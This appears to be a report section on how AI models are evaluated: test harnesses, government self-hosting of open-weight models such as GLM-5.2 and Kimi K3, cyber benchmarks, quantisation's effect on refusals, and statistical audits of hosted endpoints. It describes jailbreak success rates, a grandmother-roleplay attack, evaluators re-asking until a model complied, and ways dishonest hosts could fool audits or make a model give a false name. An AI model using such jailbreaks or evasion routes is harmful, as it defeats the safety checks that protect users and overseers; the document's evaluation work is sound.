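Token probabilities can reveal a risk that a tester would probably miss by reading only the answers. A model might refuse all 100 times a tester asks a question and still give a one-in-500 chance to a first word that leads to a harmful answer.

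Evaluators can miss unsafe output if a model's reasoning is hidden, because the model might work out a dangerous procedure there and then refuse in its answer. NVIDIA's safety container has a version of Aegis 2.0 that judges answers with and without the reasoning, but only if the endpoint returns the reasoning. The interface also doesn't require developers to disclose when a filter has sent a request to another model, as Fable 5.1's filter can, or when a newer model has taken over, as happened with GLM-5.2.

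An evaluator who needs any of this information has to ask the developer for it separately.

### Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute published its harness, Inspect, as open-source software in May 2024. An evaluator builds a test from a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the prompts and, if there are any, the correct answers. The solver controls what happens to each prompt. A simple solver sends the prompt to the model once, while an agent solver lets the model use tools over many turns and returns the result of each action to it. The scorer may compare the final answer with the correct one, run a program to check it, or have another model grade it.

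Inspect normally runs the agent's commands in a separate container, so a model trying to break into a practice server doesn't get access to the evaluator's own files. The log records every message, tool call and score. If a model fails a hacking task, the evaluator can read the log to see whether the model lacked the skill, refused, or ran into a broken tool.

The tester names the model when starting the test. Inspect can use the OpenAI-style interface or the separate interfaces of companies such as Anthropic and Google, which sometimes return details that the OpenAI-style interface has no place for. It can also start vLLM itself to run a downloaded model. METR had built its own harness but has since adopted Inspect, so a government institute and a private evaluator can now share tests with little rewriting.

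### NVIDIA NeMo Evaluator

In NeMo Evaluator, the container holds the test instead of the model, which stays outside, behind an endpoint. NVIDIA's safety container is about 506 megabytes, much smaller than a large model. It includes two content tests, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard, and a test of whether answers follow a written policy. The tester has to run the judge model separately. NVIDIA offers more than 130 benchmarks through the wider system, most of them tests of ability.

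One option prints the full configuration without running the test, so testers can check the defaults. By default, the safety container waits 30 seconds for each reply before it tries again. A model would have to produce more than 200 tokens a second to reach the 6,144-token limit in that time, and many large reasoning models are slower. With these defaults, the slowest answers may never reach the judge, and those could include the longest and most detailed harmful ones.

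A related NVIDIA tool, NeMo Auditor, tests a model with known attacks. NVIDIA's *Getting Started with Auditor and Docker* demonstrates it on a small DeepSeek model in a NIM container. On a scale where 100% means resisting every attempt, the model scored 24.3% on prompts that ask it to play a grandmother who explains how to make illegal drugs, and above 95% on similar prompts for Windows product keys. The tool discards the model's reasoning before scoring. Each request in its log also had the server stop at the first "#" or semicolon, which could cut off an answer partway through. This is a vendor's demonstration on one small model, but it shows a packaged model going through a safety scan from start to finish.

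### ModelBench and AILuminate

MLCommons, an industry and academic group that runs benchmarks, produces the AILuminate safety benchmark and ModelBench, the open-source program for running it. AILuminate covers twelve hazard categories. It has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language, and MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes four ways to use them.

| Test | Prompts | Who judges the answers | May the developer publish the result? |
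|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | An open model such as Llama Guard | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | An open model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private evaluator | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | MLCommons' private evaluator | Yes |

Developers can train a model on the practice prompts, so the private set gives a fairer result. But the official test sends its prompts to an endpoint that the developer or a hosting company runs, and whoever runs the endpoint could record all 12,000 of them. MLCommons can update the prompts and forbid cheating, but it can't prevent the prompts from being recorded.

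The official test accepts anything with a chat-style interface, including several models working together or a model with filters, so the score applies to the whole system.

MLCommons grades each system against a reference system. If the reference gave 240 unacceptable answers to the 12,000 prompts, a system with more than 720 would get "Poor", one with between 120 and 360 would get "Good", and one with fewer than 120 would get "Very Good". "Excellent" requires unacceptable answers to less than 0.1% of prompts, or fewer than 12, regardless of how the reference performed. The grades are easy to understand, but each prompt gets only one reply, so the test doesn't show whether a persistent user could get unacceptable answers over a long conversation. It also covers ordinary chatbot hazards, so it is a poor substitute for expert tests of hacking or biological weapons.

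MLCommons also has a draft jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much worse a system does when prompts include attempts to bypass its safeguards. While developing it, MLCommons focuses on open-weight models and does not name them in the report.

### Sending a closed model in a container

A container could in principle carry a closed model to an evaluator. The developer would pack the weights, tokenizer, chat template and inference code into it, and add the product's filters if the evaluator wanted to test the whole system. The developer would then put the container in a private registry and give the evaluator a password and a digest. The evaluator would download the container, check it against the digest, disconnect the machine from the internet and start the model. The container would open an OpenAI-style endpoint on the local machine, and the evaluator would enter the endpoint's address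 in the harness.

Unlike with a developer-run endpoint, the developer would never see the test prompts and couldn't change the model during the test. However, the evaluator would need suitable hardware. Google, for example, runs its Gemini models largely on its own chips, and a container built for those wouldn't work on an evaluator's NVIDIA processors.

A bigger problem is that an ordinary container does not keep the weights secret. The operating system isolates a container from other programs mainly to protect the host. Whoever administers the host can open the container's files, copy the whole container or read the program's memory while it runs. NVIDIA's example even saves the downloaded model in an ordinary folder on the host to avoid downloading it again.

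Encrypting the weight files would protect them in transit and on disk. But the program has to decrypt the weights before using them, and the administrator could then copy them, or the key, from memory. The developer could make this harder by hiding the key or limiting what the container does, but would still be relying on the evaluator's honesty and security. Secure enclaves are designed to prevent this kind of copying.

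### MedPerf: sending models to hospital data

Medicine already has a working system for sending packaged models to private test data. Hospitals can't freely share patients' scans, and a model that works in one hospital may fail in another with different machines or patients. MLCommons and a large group of hospitals and universities built MedPerf to test models where the data are, and described it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

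A MedPerf benchmark uses three containers. The first converts a hospital's scans and expert labels into a standard form. The second holds the model, which makes a prediction for each scan, such as the outline of a tumour. The third scores the predictions against the labels. The hospital runs all three on its own machines, looks at the results and decides whether to send them to MedPerf's central server. The server keeps a register of the benchmarks, containers and results, and never receives the scans. It also records a hash for each container, so every hospital can check that it is running the same one.

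In the largest early trial, a 2022 competition to outline brain tumours, the organisers used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 healthcare sites on six continents. The trial showed that many institutions, including those with little experience of running AI, can run the same packaged models on their own data without the data leaving their buildings.

An evaluator's secret prompts would replace the scans, and the rest of the design could stay much the same. The evaluator could withhold individual answers and release only a score, as a hospital does. However, a standard MedPerf container protects the hospital's data but gives the model's owner no technical protection, because the hospital controls the machine. That is easier to accept for a research model entered in a competition than for an expensive commercial one. The tumour models were also small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware,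 whereas a model the size of GLM-5.3 needs far more.

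## How government evaluators run downloaded weights

A government evaluator can test an open-weight model through the developer's endpoint, or download the files and run them itself. The fullest public account of a government hosting a model itself comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, the standards institute. NIST was calling the centre CAISSI by late 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and NIST (2026) published the assessment on 17 July.

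### From download to running model

According to an appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, using NVIDIA H200, B200 and B300 graphics processors. They ran the agent tests in Inspect, the UK institute's harness.

CAISI sent no prompts to Z.ai's endpoint or to the other companies that host GLM-5.2. It warns that tests through those services might give different results, especially tests of safeguards and security. A refusal there might come from the host's filters. Self-hosting also keeps CAISI's private tests away from Z.ai, though CAISI doesn't mention secrecy as a reason. These tests include its sensitive biology questions and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language.

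CAISI could not run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on its own machines, so it queried them through cloud services. Its report therefore compares a model that ran on CAISI's machines with models that ran on other people's.

The staff then had to choose between two versions of GLM-5.2, an unquantised one with 16 bits per weight and one in FP8, which uses 8. CAISI chose FP8 because Z.ai "seems" to serve that version to its own users, based on a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model endpoints. The choice makes sense for measuring what most customers get. But an attacker with enough hardware could run the 16-bit version, so CAISI also needed to know whether the FP8 version was noticeably weaker.

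### Settings and the check against Z.ai's scores

CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings for conversation length, answer length, output randomness, system prompt and amount of reasoning. It also kept the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, as Z.ai advises.

CAISI checked the set-up by repeating two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition). It reproduced both results and took this as evidence that it had made no serving errors and that the FP8 version was not significantly worse.

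This check is sensible but can only catch large faults. CAISI's own GPQA-Diamond score for GLM-5.2 was 91.4%, with a standard error of 2 points, so a loss of three or four points could easily go unnoticed. In both tests, the model also gives a single answer to a single question, so an error that appears only when it uses tools over many turns would not affect either score.

For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt suggested by Z.ai that tells the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, a loss of about three to six problems on a set of 58 from the Stanford Math Tournament. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on that set and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 95.7%, so leaving out the prompt would have reversed their order. CAISI doesn't explain the effect, but the prompt may help the model write its answer in a form that the scoring program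 recognises.

For the longer tasks, CAISI gave every model the same budget, counted in "weighted tokens". An agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so it reads the same text again and again, and rereading is cheap because the server can reuse earlier work. The formula reflects this:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 distinct tokens, but repetition brings the total sent to 10 million. Its weighted total is 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000 tokens, just under the limit of 500,000 that CAISI set for SWE-bench Verified. The limit for PortBench was one million.

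### How many processors the weights need

Evaluators can work out the minimum hardware with one line of arithmetic:

processors needed = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory per processor, rounded up

GLM-5.2 has 753,329,940,480 parameters, according to noze's article on *GLM-5.3*. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the weights fill about 753 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights need six H200s (753 ÷ 141 is 5.3). At 16 bits per parameter, they need eleven. The table also covers the B200, which has 180 gigabytes, the B300, which has 288, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has about 2.8 trillion parameters. Cloud companies usually rent out these processors in servers of eight, so the table gives the number of servers in brackets.

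| Model and precision | Size of weights | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, 8 bits | 753 GB | 6 (1 server) | 5 (1) | 3 (1) |
| GLM-5.2, 16 bits | 1,507 GB | 11 (2) | 9 (2) | 6 (1) |
| Kimi K3, 8 bits | 2,800 GB | 20 (3) | 16 (2) | 10 (2) |
| Kimi K3, 16 bits | 5,600 GB | 40 (5) | 32 (4) | 20 (3) |

These are minimums, because the engine also needs memory for the conversations it is handling, and agent tests produce very long ones. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 375 for conversations when it runs GLM-5.2 at 8 bits. Two B200 servers running Kimi K3 at 8 bits would have only 80 gigabytes left, so a tester would probably rent a third.

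Choosing FP8 therefore halved the number of H200 or B200 servers CAISI needed for each copy of GLM-5.2. A tester who wants results quickly runs several copies at once, and the saving applies to each one.

### NIST looks for a host

Early in 2026, before any of these tests, NIST published a "sources sought" notice asking companies whether they could do the hosting. The US government uses these notices to find out who could do a job before it invites bids. According to Hansen, a reporter at the government technology site MeriTalk, NIST wanted a company that could quickly set up newly released open-weight models, run them accurately and with validation, scale up fast and stay reliable. NIST also specified that the host should not retain inference data, meaning the prompts and the model's answers.

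The demand for speed makes sense because anyone can misuse an open-weight model from the day its developer uploads it. The demand about data would protect CAISI's private questions, but that protection depends on the host keeping its promise.

Companies had until 10 March to reply, and NIST expected to award a contract by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. It is unclear whether NIST did. In July, CAISI said the servers that ran GLM-5.2 were its own.

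### DeepSeek V4 Pro on public and private tests

An evaluator that runs the weights privately can test a model on questions the developer has never seen, and the results can change the verdict on the model. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it published the results on 1 May. It ran the model on H200 and B200 GPUs and reproduced the developer's GPQA-Diamond result as a check.

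On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (public) | 90% | 91% |
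| FrontierScience (public) | 74% | 72% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (private) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | 46% | 63% |

The gap is small or absent on the public tests in the table and large on the other two. DeepSeek's training data may have included public test questions, or V4 Pro may have been weaker at long programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, which PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 measure. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. GLM-5.2 showed a similar pattern in July. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured 41.7% on PortBench, well below even Opus 4.6.

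CAISI's figure of eight months comes from item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students who take different questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts θ to a scale on which 200 points multiply the odds of success by about three. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI calculates the lag in months by comparing a model's score with the trend among leading American models.

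The UK institute measured a shorter lag, though only in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models on 70 short tasks and on "cyber ranges", simulated networks for the model to attack. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, a 32-step range that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open-weight models from most of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

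Like CAISI, the UK institute avoided the developers' own services. It believes it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adapt its methods to get the best from them. At the developers' list prices, one full attempt at The Last Ones would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with $85 with Opus 4.5. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro, which makes up for some of the difference in capability.

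### Testing Kimi K3 before the weights were out

Kimi K3 was harder to test. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, without waiting for the weights.

They ran only "a selective set of cyber evaluations" and attribute this to the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", a phrase they don't explain. With no public weights to download, they probably reached the model through an endpoint that Moonshot or another company ran, which would have been a good reason to hold back private tests. This explanation fits the UK institute's stated plan to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public.

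The cuts made the result less certain because the institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from one benchmark, ExploitBench, while the other models' estimates came from a wider range of tasks. In ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and must try to build the most powerful attack it can from each. The score is the share of 16 possible capabilities that the attacks achieve, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses.

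Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but Kimi K3 never ran its own code. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself once someone gave it a way in, though their test range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

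The public therefore had a government warning four days before the promised release of the weights. A full assessment would have been more reliable, but it would probably have come weeks after the upload, since CAISI needed 22 days to finish assessing GLM-5.2.

### GLM-5.3 and a wrong score in Japan

NIST published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026, 20 days after Z.ai uploaded the weights. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

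The Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) covers an assessment that Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published on 30 October. The institute found that Z.ai's new model, GLM-5.3, was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at producing attack code, but it nearly reached the opposite conclusion. In its first run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for the older GLM-5.2. Taken at face value, this meant that the new model was almost harmless.

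The staff found in the logs that on 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that grades an attack, so it got no points on those tasks whatever it had written. The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of its turns. The staff then changed three harness settings at once so that the harness sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it, included the reasoning it received in the context, and explicitly asked for reasoning mode.

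Calls to the grading tool rose from 19 to 181, and GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. GLM-5.3 had now built the most serious kind of attack on eight tasks, compared with none for GLM-5.2 and one for Opus 4.8. The institute could not tell how much each of the three changes had contributed.

GLM-5.3's chat template can keep earlier reasoning in the conversation only if the harness sends that reasoning back. A GPQA-Diamond check of the kind CAISI used would probably have missed the fault, because the model answers each question in a single turn and there is no earlier reasoning to send back. The Japanese staff caught it because the result was so implausible, given that Z.ai and others had already reported that GLM-5.3 was a strong attacker. With an unknown model and a less extreme score, they might well have believed the first result.

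Several organisations have now run ExploitBench on the two GLM models, and their scores differ. The table converts them all to percentages.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| US testers | 21.4% | about 61% |
| US and UK testers together | 24% | not tested |
| Japanese testers, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japanese testers, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% |

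Part of the difference comes from the number of attempts. The Japanese institute gave GLM-5.3 one attempt at each task, while CAISI took the best of three. Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 also describes three runs, with credit for anything the model achieved in any of them. If a model manages some step in 30% of its runs, it will manage it at least once in three runs about 66% of the time. But the Japanese institute's single-attempt score is close to Z.ai's, so the harness must matter too. Excluding the faulty first run, all the testers found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at this work.

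The tests were fairly cheap. The Japanese institute estimated the usage fees for GLM-5.3's 41 tasks at $679, and the runs took about 74 hours. The institute noted that the flaws in ExploitBench are already public, so the model may have seen solutions in training. It also noted that breaking V8 alone does not get an attacker through Chrome's other defences.

### Safeguards off, safeguards on

All of CAISI's comparisons between open and closed models depend on how it handled safeguards. To measure ability, CAISI tested Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards disabled. It tested the closed models as the public gets them, with filters on, when it measured safeguards. GLM-5.2 ran without added filters in both sets of tests, and every model kept its trained refusals.

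Turning the filters off is reasonable for a test of ability, but the resulting scores may not show what most people could get from a filtered model. With filters off, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. An ordinary customer using Opus 4.8 might get much less than 38.1%, while anyone who could run GLM-5.2 could get its full 21.4%. The weaker model might therefore be more useful to a criminal with no special access.

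CAISI's safeguard results support this. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the best of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a criminal purpose, GLM-5.2 never refused. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

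GLM-5.3 may be easier still to misuse. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the tests, so these figures deserve some caution, but they are consistent with the government institutes' tests, in which neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 refused to develop attacks.

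Comparing a bare model with a filtered product is a fair way to judge what protects a user from harmful answers, provided the user runs the open model themselves. It is a poor guide to Z.ai's own service, which may have filters that CAISI never tested. It also doesn't show whether Z.ai or Anthropic is better at training a model to refuse, because the closed models were tested with their filters on. To find that out, CAISI would also have to run the safeguard tests on the closed models with the filters off.

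The settings also suit the UK institute's question of how long defenders have to prepare before anybody can use today's best attack skills without restriction. The closed model's score with filters off shows the skill that defenders need to prepare for, and the open model's score shows how much of that skill is already available without restriction. The open model's score is probably too low. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, and AISI asked again until it complied. CAISI did not test any model with its trained refusals removed, although anyone who has the weights can remove them.

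## Checking that the tested copy matches the model people use

Japan's first score for GLM-5.3 was wrong because the harness mishandled a correct set of files. Repeating known tests helps with this problem. An evaluator can also run a set of files correctly and later find out that users get a different set. Checking for this requires hashes and signatures if the evaluator has the files, and statistics if the model is on someone else's machine.

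### The serving engine

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (*The Silent Hyperparameter*, 2026) measured how much the serving engine alone can change a score. They ran five open models on five engines and, as the reference, on Hugging Face's Transformers library. They kept the weights, prompts, 16-bit precision and processor type the same, and set the engines to always pick the most probable token. The table gives the scores, in percent, for a small reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on the outputs of its larger R1.

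| Engine | GSM8K (school mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 78.5 | 33.3 | 20.6 |
| vLLM | 78.3 | 33.8 | 25.1 |
| SGLang | 78.2 | 31.3 | 22.3 |
| llama.cpp | 78.2 | 31.8 | 22.9 |
| LMDeploy | 73.5 | 35.9 | 22.3 |
| Ollama | 61.9 | 27.3 | 19.4 |

Two of Ollama's defaults explain much of its 16.6-point loss on GSM8K. It added a second start-of-text marker and penalised the model for repeating words. Removing the marker alone raised the score by 7.35 points, and switching off the penalty alone raised it by 11.67.

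A tester can correct defaults like these after finding them. Smaller differences remain because engines round and add numbers in different ways. For example, Ollama's prefix caching reuses earlier work on the start of a prompt, and turning it off raised the same model's GPQA-Diamond score by 3.5 points, or seven questions out of 198. Turning it off in llama.cpp lowered the score by one question. No single optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores.

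The engine also affected safety. On JailbreakBench, a set of adversarial prompts, the DeepSeek model's vulnerability varied by 8.9 points between engines. An evaluator who measures the refusal rate on vLLM therefore can't assume it will be the same for someone running the model on Ollama at home.

Pape and colleagues want testers to report the engine and its version, the exact files, the hardware, the sampling settings and how they handled the chat template. Of 2,257 papers that ran open models locally and shared no code, only 36% named the engine.

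### Different answers at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when it received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City", and the answers split further from there.

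The variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the graphics processor divides up its sums. The answer to one person's prompt can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines rewrote the affected operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers in its test were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

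An evaluator who runs the weights can accept the slower speed. One who tests through an endpoint usually doesn't have that option and has to repeat each test to see how much the results vary. Repetition doesn't correct a fault that affects every run, such as Ollama's extra marker.

### Quantisation and refusals

A quantised copy can keep its abilities but refuse fewer harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantised copies of six small models with less compressed versions. In nine copies, a standard measure of text quality improved or fell by less than two points, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. These nine included seven of the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods.

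Reproducing a developer's science or mathematics score, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2, is therefore weak evidence that a compressed copy still refuses properly. CAISI's choice of an 8-bit version was probably safe, though, because refusal rates changed by less than three points in the 8-bit copies in Kadadekar's study.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) used 8-bit copies as a control. In one test, Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. Switching to 8 bits changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of the prompts, but the changes in the two directions roughly cancelled out. A few cases where a quantised model answers a prompt that the original refused are therefore poor evidence of a general effect.

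Kaya instead counted the changes in each direction. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B stopped complying with 54 and started complying with 13, a net fall of 41 prompts, or 10.3 percentage points. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the fall was not clearly an improvement. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, continued from a compliant opening into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. A third model showed no significant change.

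Kaya then replaced the real rounding errors with random errors of the same size. These had almost no effect on average, while reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the change in behaviour. The pattern of errors mattered, so the change can't be predicted from the number of bits alone. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format in llama.cpp, did not shift the behaviour of either Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B, and none of Kadadekar's six Q4_K_M copies lost its refusals while keeping its quality.

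Neither study tested models with more than about 7 billion parameters, so the effects could be quite different in a model the size of GLM-5.3. The quantised versions of GLM-5.3 could also differ from one another, so an evaluator would have to test refusals in each popular version separately.

### Moonshot's checks on companies that host Kimi K2

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how badly a chat template can fail. On a test of about 4,000 requests, Kimi K2 made 1,286 successful tool calls through Moonshot's own endpoint. The same model on vLLM made 218.

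The main cause of the failures was that vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn. It also converted empty messages into a list, which the template printed as stray code in the prompt, and its parser rejected valid tool calls if their labels differed slightly from Moonshot's format. After Moonshot corrected the template, successful calls rose to about 1,000.

Another 318 calls still failed, some because the model tried to use tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the available tools. The Enforcer isn't in the repository, so a tester who ran the weights correctly could still see more failed calls than Moonshot's customers do.

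The test was Moonshot's K2 Vendor Verifier, which the company made to check other hosts of the model. It sends a fixed set of prompts to the host and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's endpoint, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* recorded 1,958 tool calls by Kimi K2 Thinking on the company's main endpoint and 1,703 on the American host Fireworks, all correctly formed. The test required the model's decisions about when to call a tool to be at least 73% similar to those on Moonshot's endpoint. Moonshot probably set the threshold that low because it ran the test at a temperature of 1, where even two runs on the same server would differ.

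Moonshot released a broader verifier with Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that many of the strange scores users had reported came from wrong sampling settings, so the first check is whether the host enforces the right ones. Other checks cover images, tool calls and programming. Another uses competition mathematics problems, whose answers are long enough that they can expose memory faults and damage from quantisation. Moonshot's own endpoint scores 98.4% on these problems. Running all the checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before release.

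The verifier is useful for finding honest mistakes, but none of its checks measures refusals. Most of its prompts are also public, so a dishonest host could recognise them and send them to a better copy of the model.

### File hashes and digital signatures

An evaluator can check downloaded files against the developer's hashes, but someone who takes over the developer's web page could replace both the files and the hashes.

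A digital signature deals with that problem. The developer lists the hashes of all the files in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, supports a model-signing method based on Sigstore, a system for signing software. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue.

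A valid signature proves who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the model is safe, that its published scores are right, or that a company's endpoint runs those files. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that most people who run models at home use quantised copies, often made by someone other than the developer. That person could tamper with the weights while compressing them and then sign the result with a valid key.

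Repeating the quantisation and checking that the hashes match would rule this out. Liu and Tsai looked at 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything needed to repeat it. All of them left out the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, and GGUF has no field for it.

Liu and Tsai couldn't reproduce any of the Q4_K_M files using only the published details of four Qwen repositories. When they added one compiler setting and, for some models, the precision of each tensor, they reproduced seven of eight quantised files exactly. Publishers could therefore make many of these copies checkable with little work by publishing these details too. A matching hash wouldn't show that a copy works, and *Broken on Arrival* (2026) is about broken quantised files in public registries.

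### Statistical tests for a remote endpoint

An endpoint returns text, so there is no file to hash. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical test instead. The tester sends the same prompts repeatedly to a trusted copy and to the endpoint, with the same settings, and checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then calculates

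distance = similarity within the trusted set + similarity within the endpoint's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

Suppose the tester asks the trusted copy and the endpoint to name a colour, and collects four one-word answers from each. The trusted copy returns "blue" three times and "red" once, while the endpoint returns "red" three times and "blue" once. Within each set, three of the six possible pairs match, so the similarity is 0.5. Between the sets, six of the 16 pairs match, so the similarity is 0.375. The distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

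To judge whether 0.25 is large, the tester shuffles the eight answers into two new groups of four and calculates the distance again. There are 70 ways to divide them, and 34 give a distance of at least 0.25. A gap this big would arise by chance almost half the time, so the tester has no reason to suspect the endpoint. With 40 answers from each copy in the same proportions, the probability would fall to about one in 67,000, and the tester would conclude that the two differ.

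Real tests use many prompts and longer answers. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the method had a median power of 77.4%, so it typically caught about three in four models altered by quantisation or watermarking (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-written). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit, and 11 failed.

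All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as a different model's would. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and says that nobody shared the results with the company before publication. A failed test shows only that the endpoint's answers differ from the original model's. The cause might be quantisation, a watermark or a badly implemented setting, and the endpoint might be more or less safe than the original.

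### Hosts that try to avoid detection

A host that substitutes a cheaper copy to save money can make this much harder to detect by using the copy for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that Model Equality Testing did no better than chance when an 8-bit copy answered only a fifth of the requests. A host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, because models rarely have information about whether they are quantised, and the host can use a system prompt to make them give a false name.

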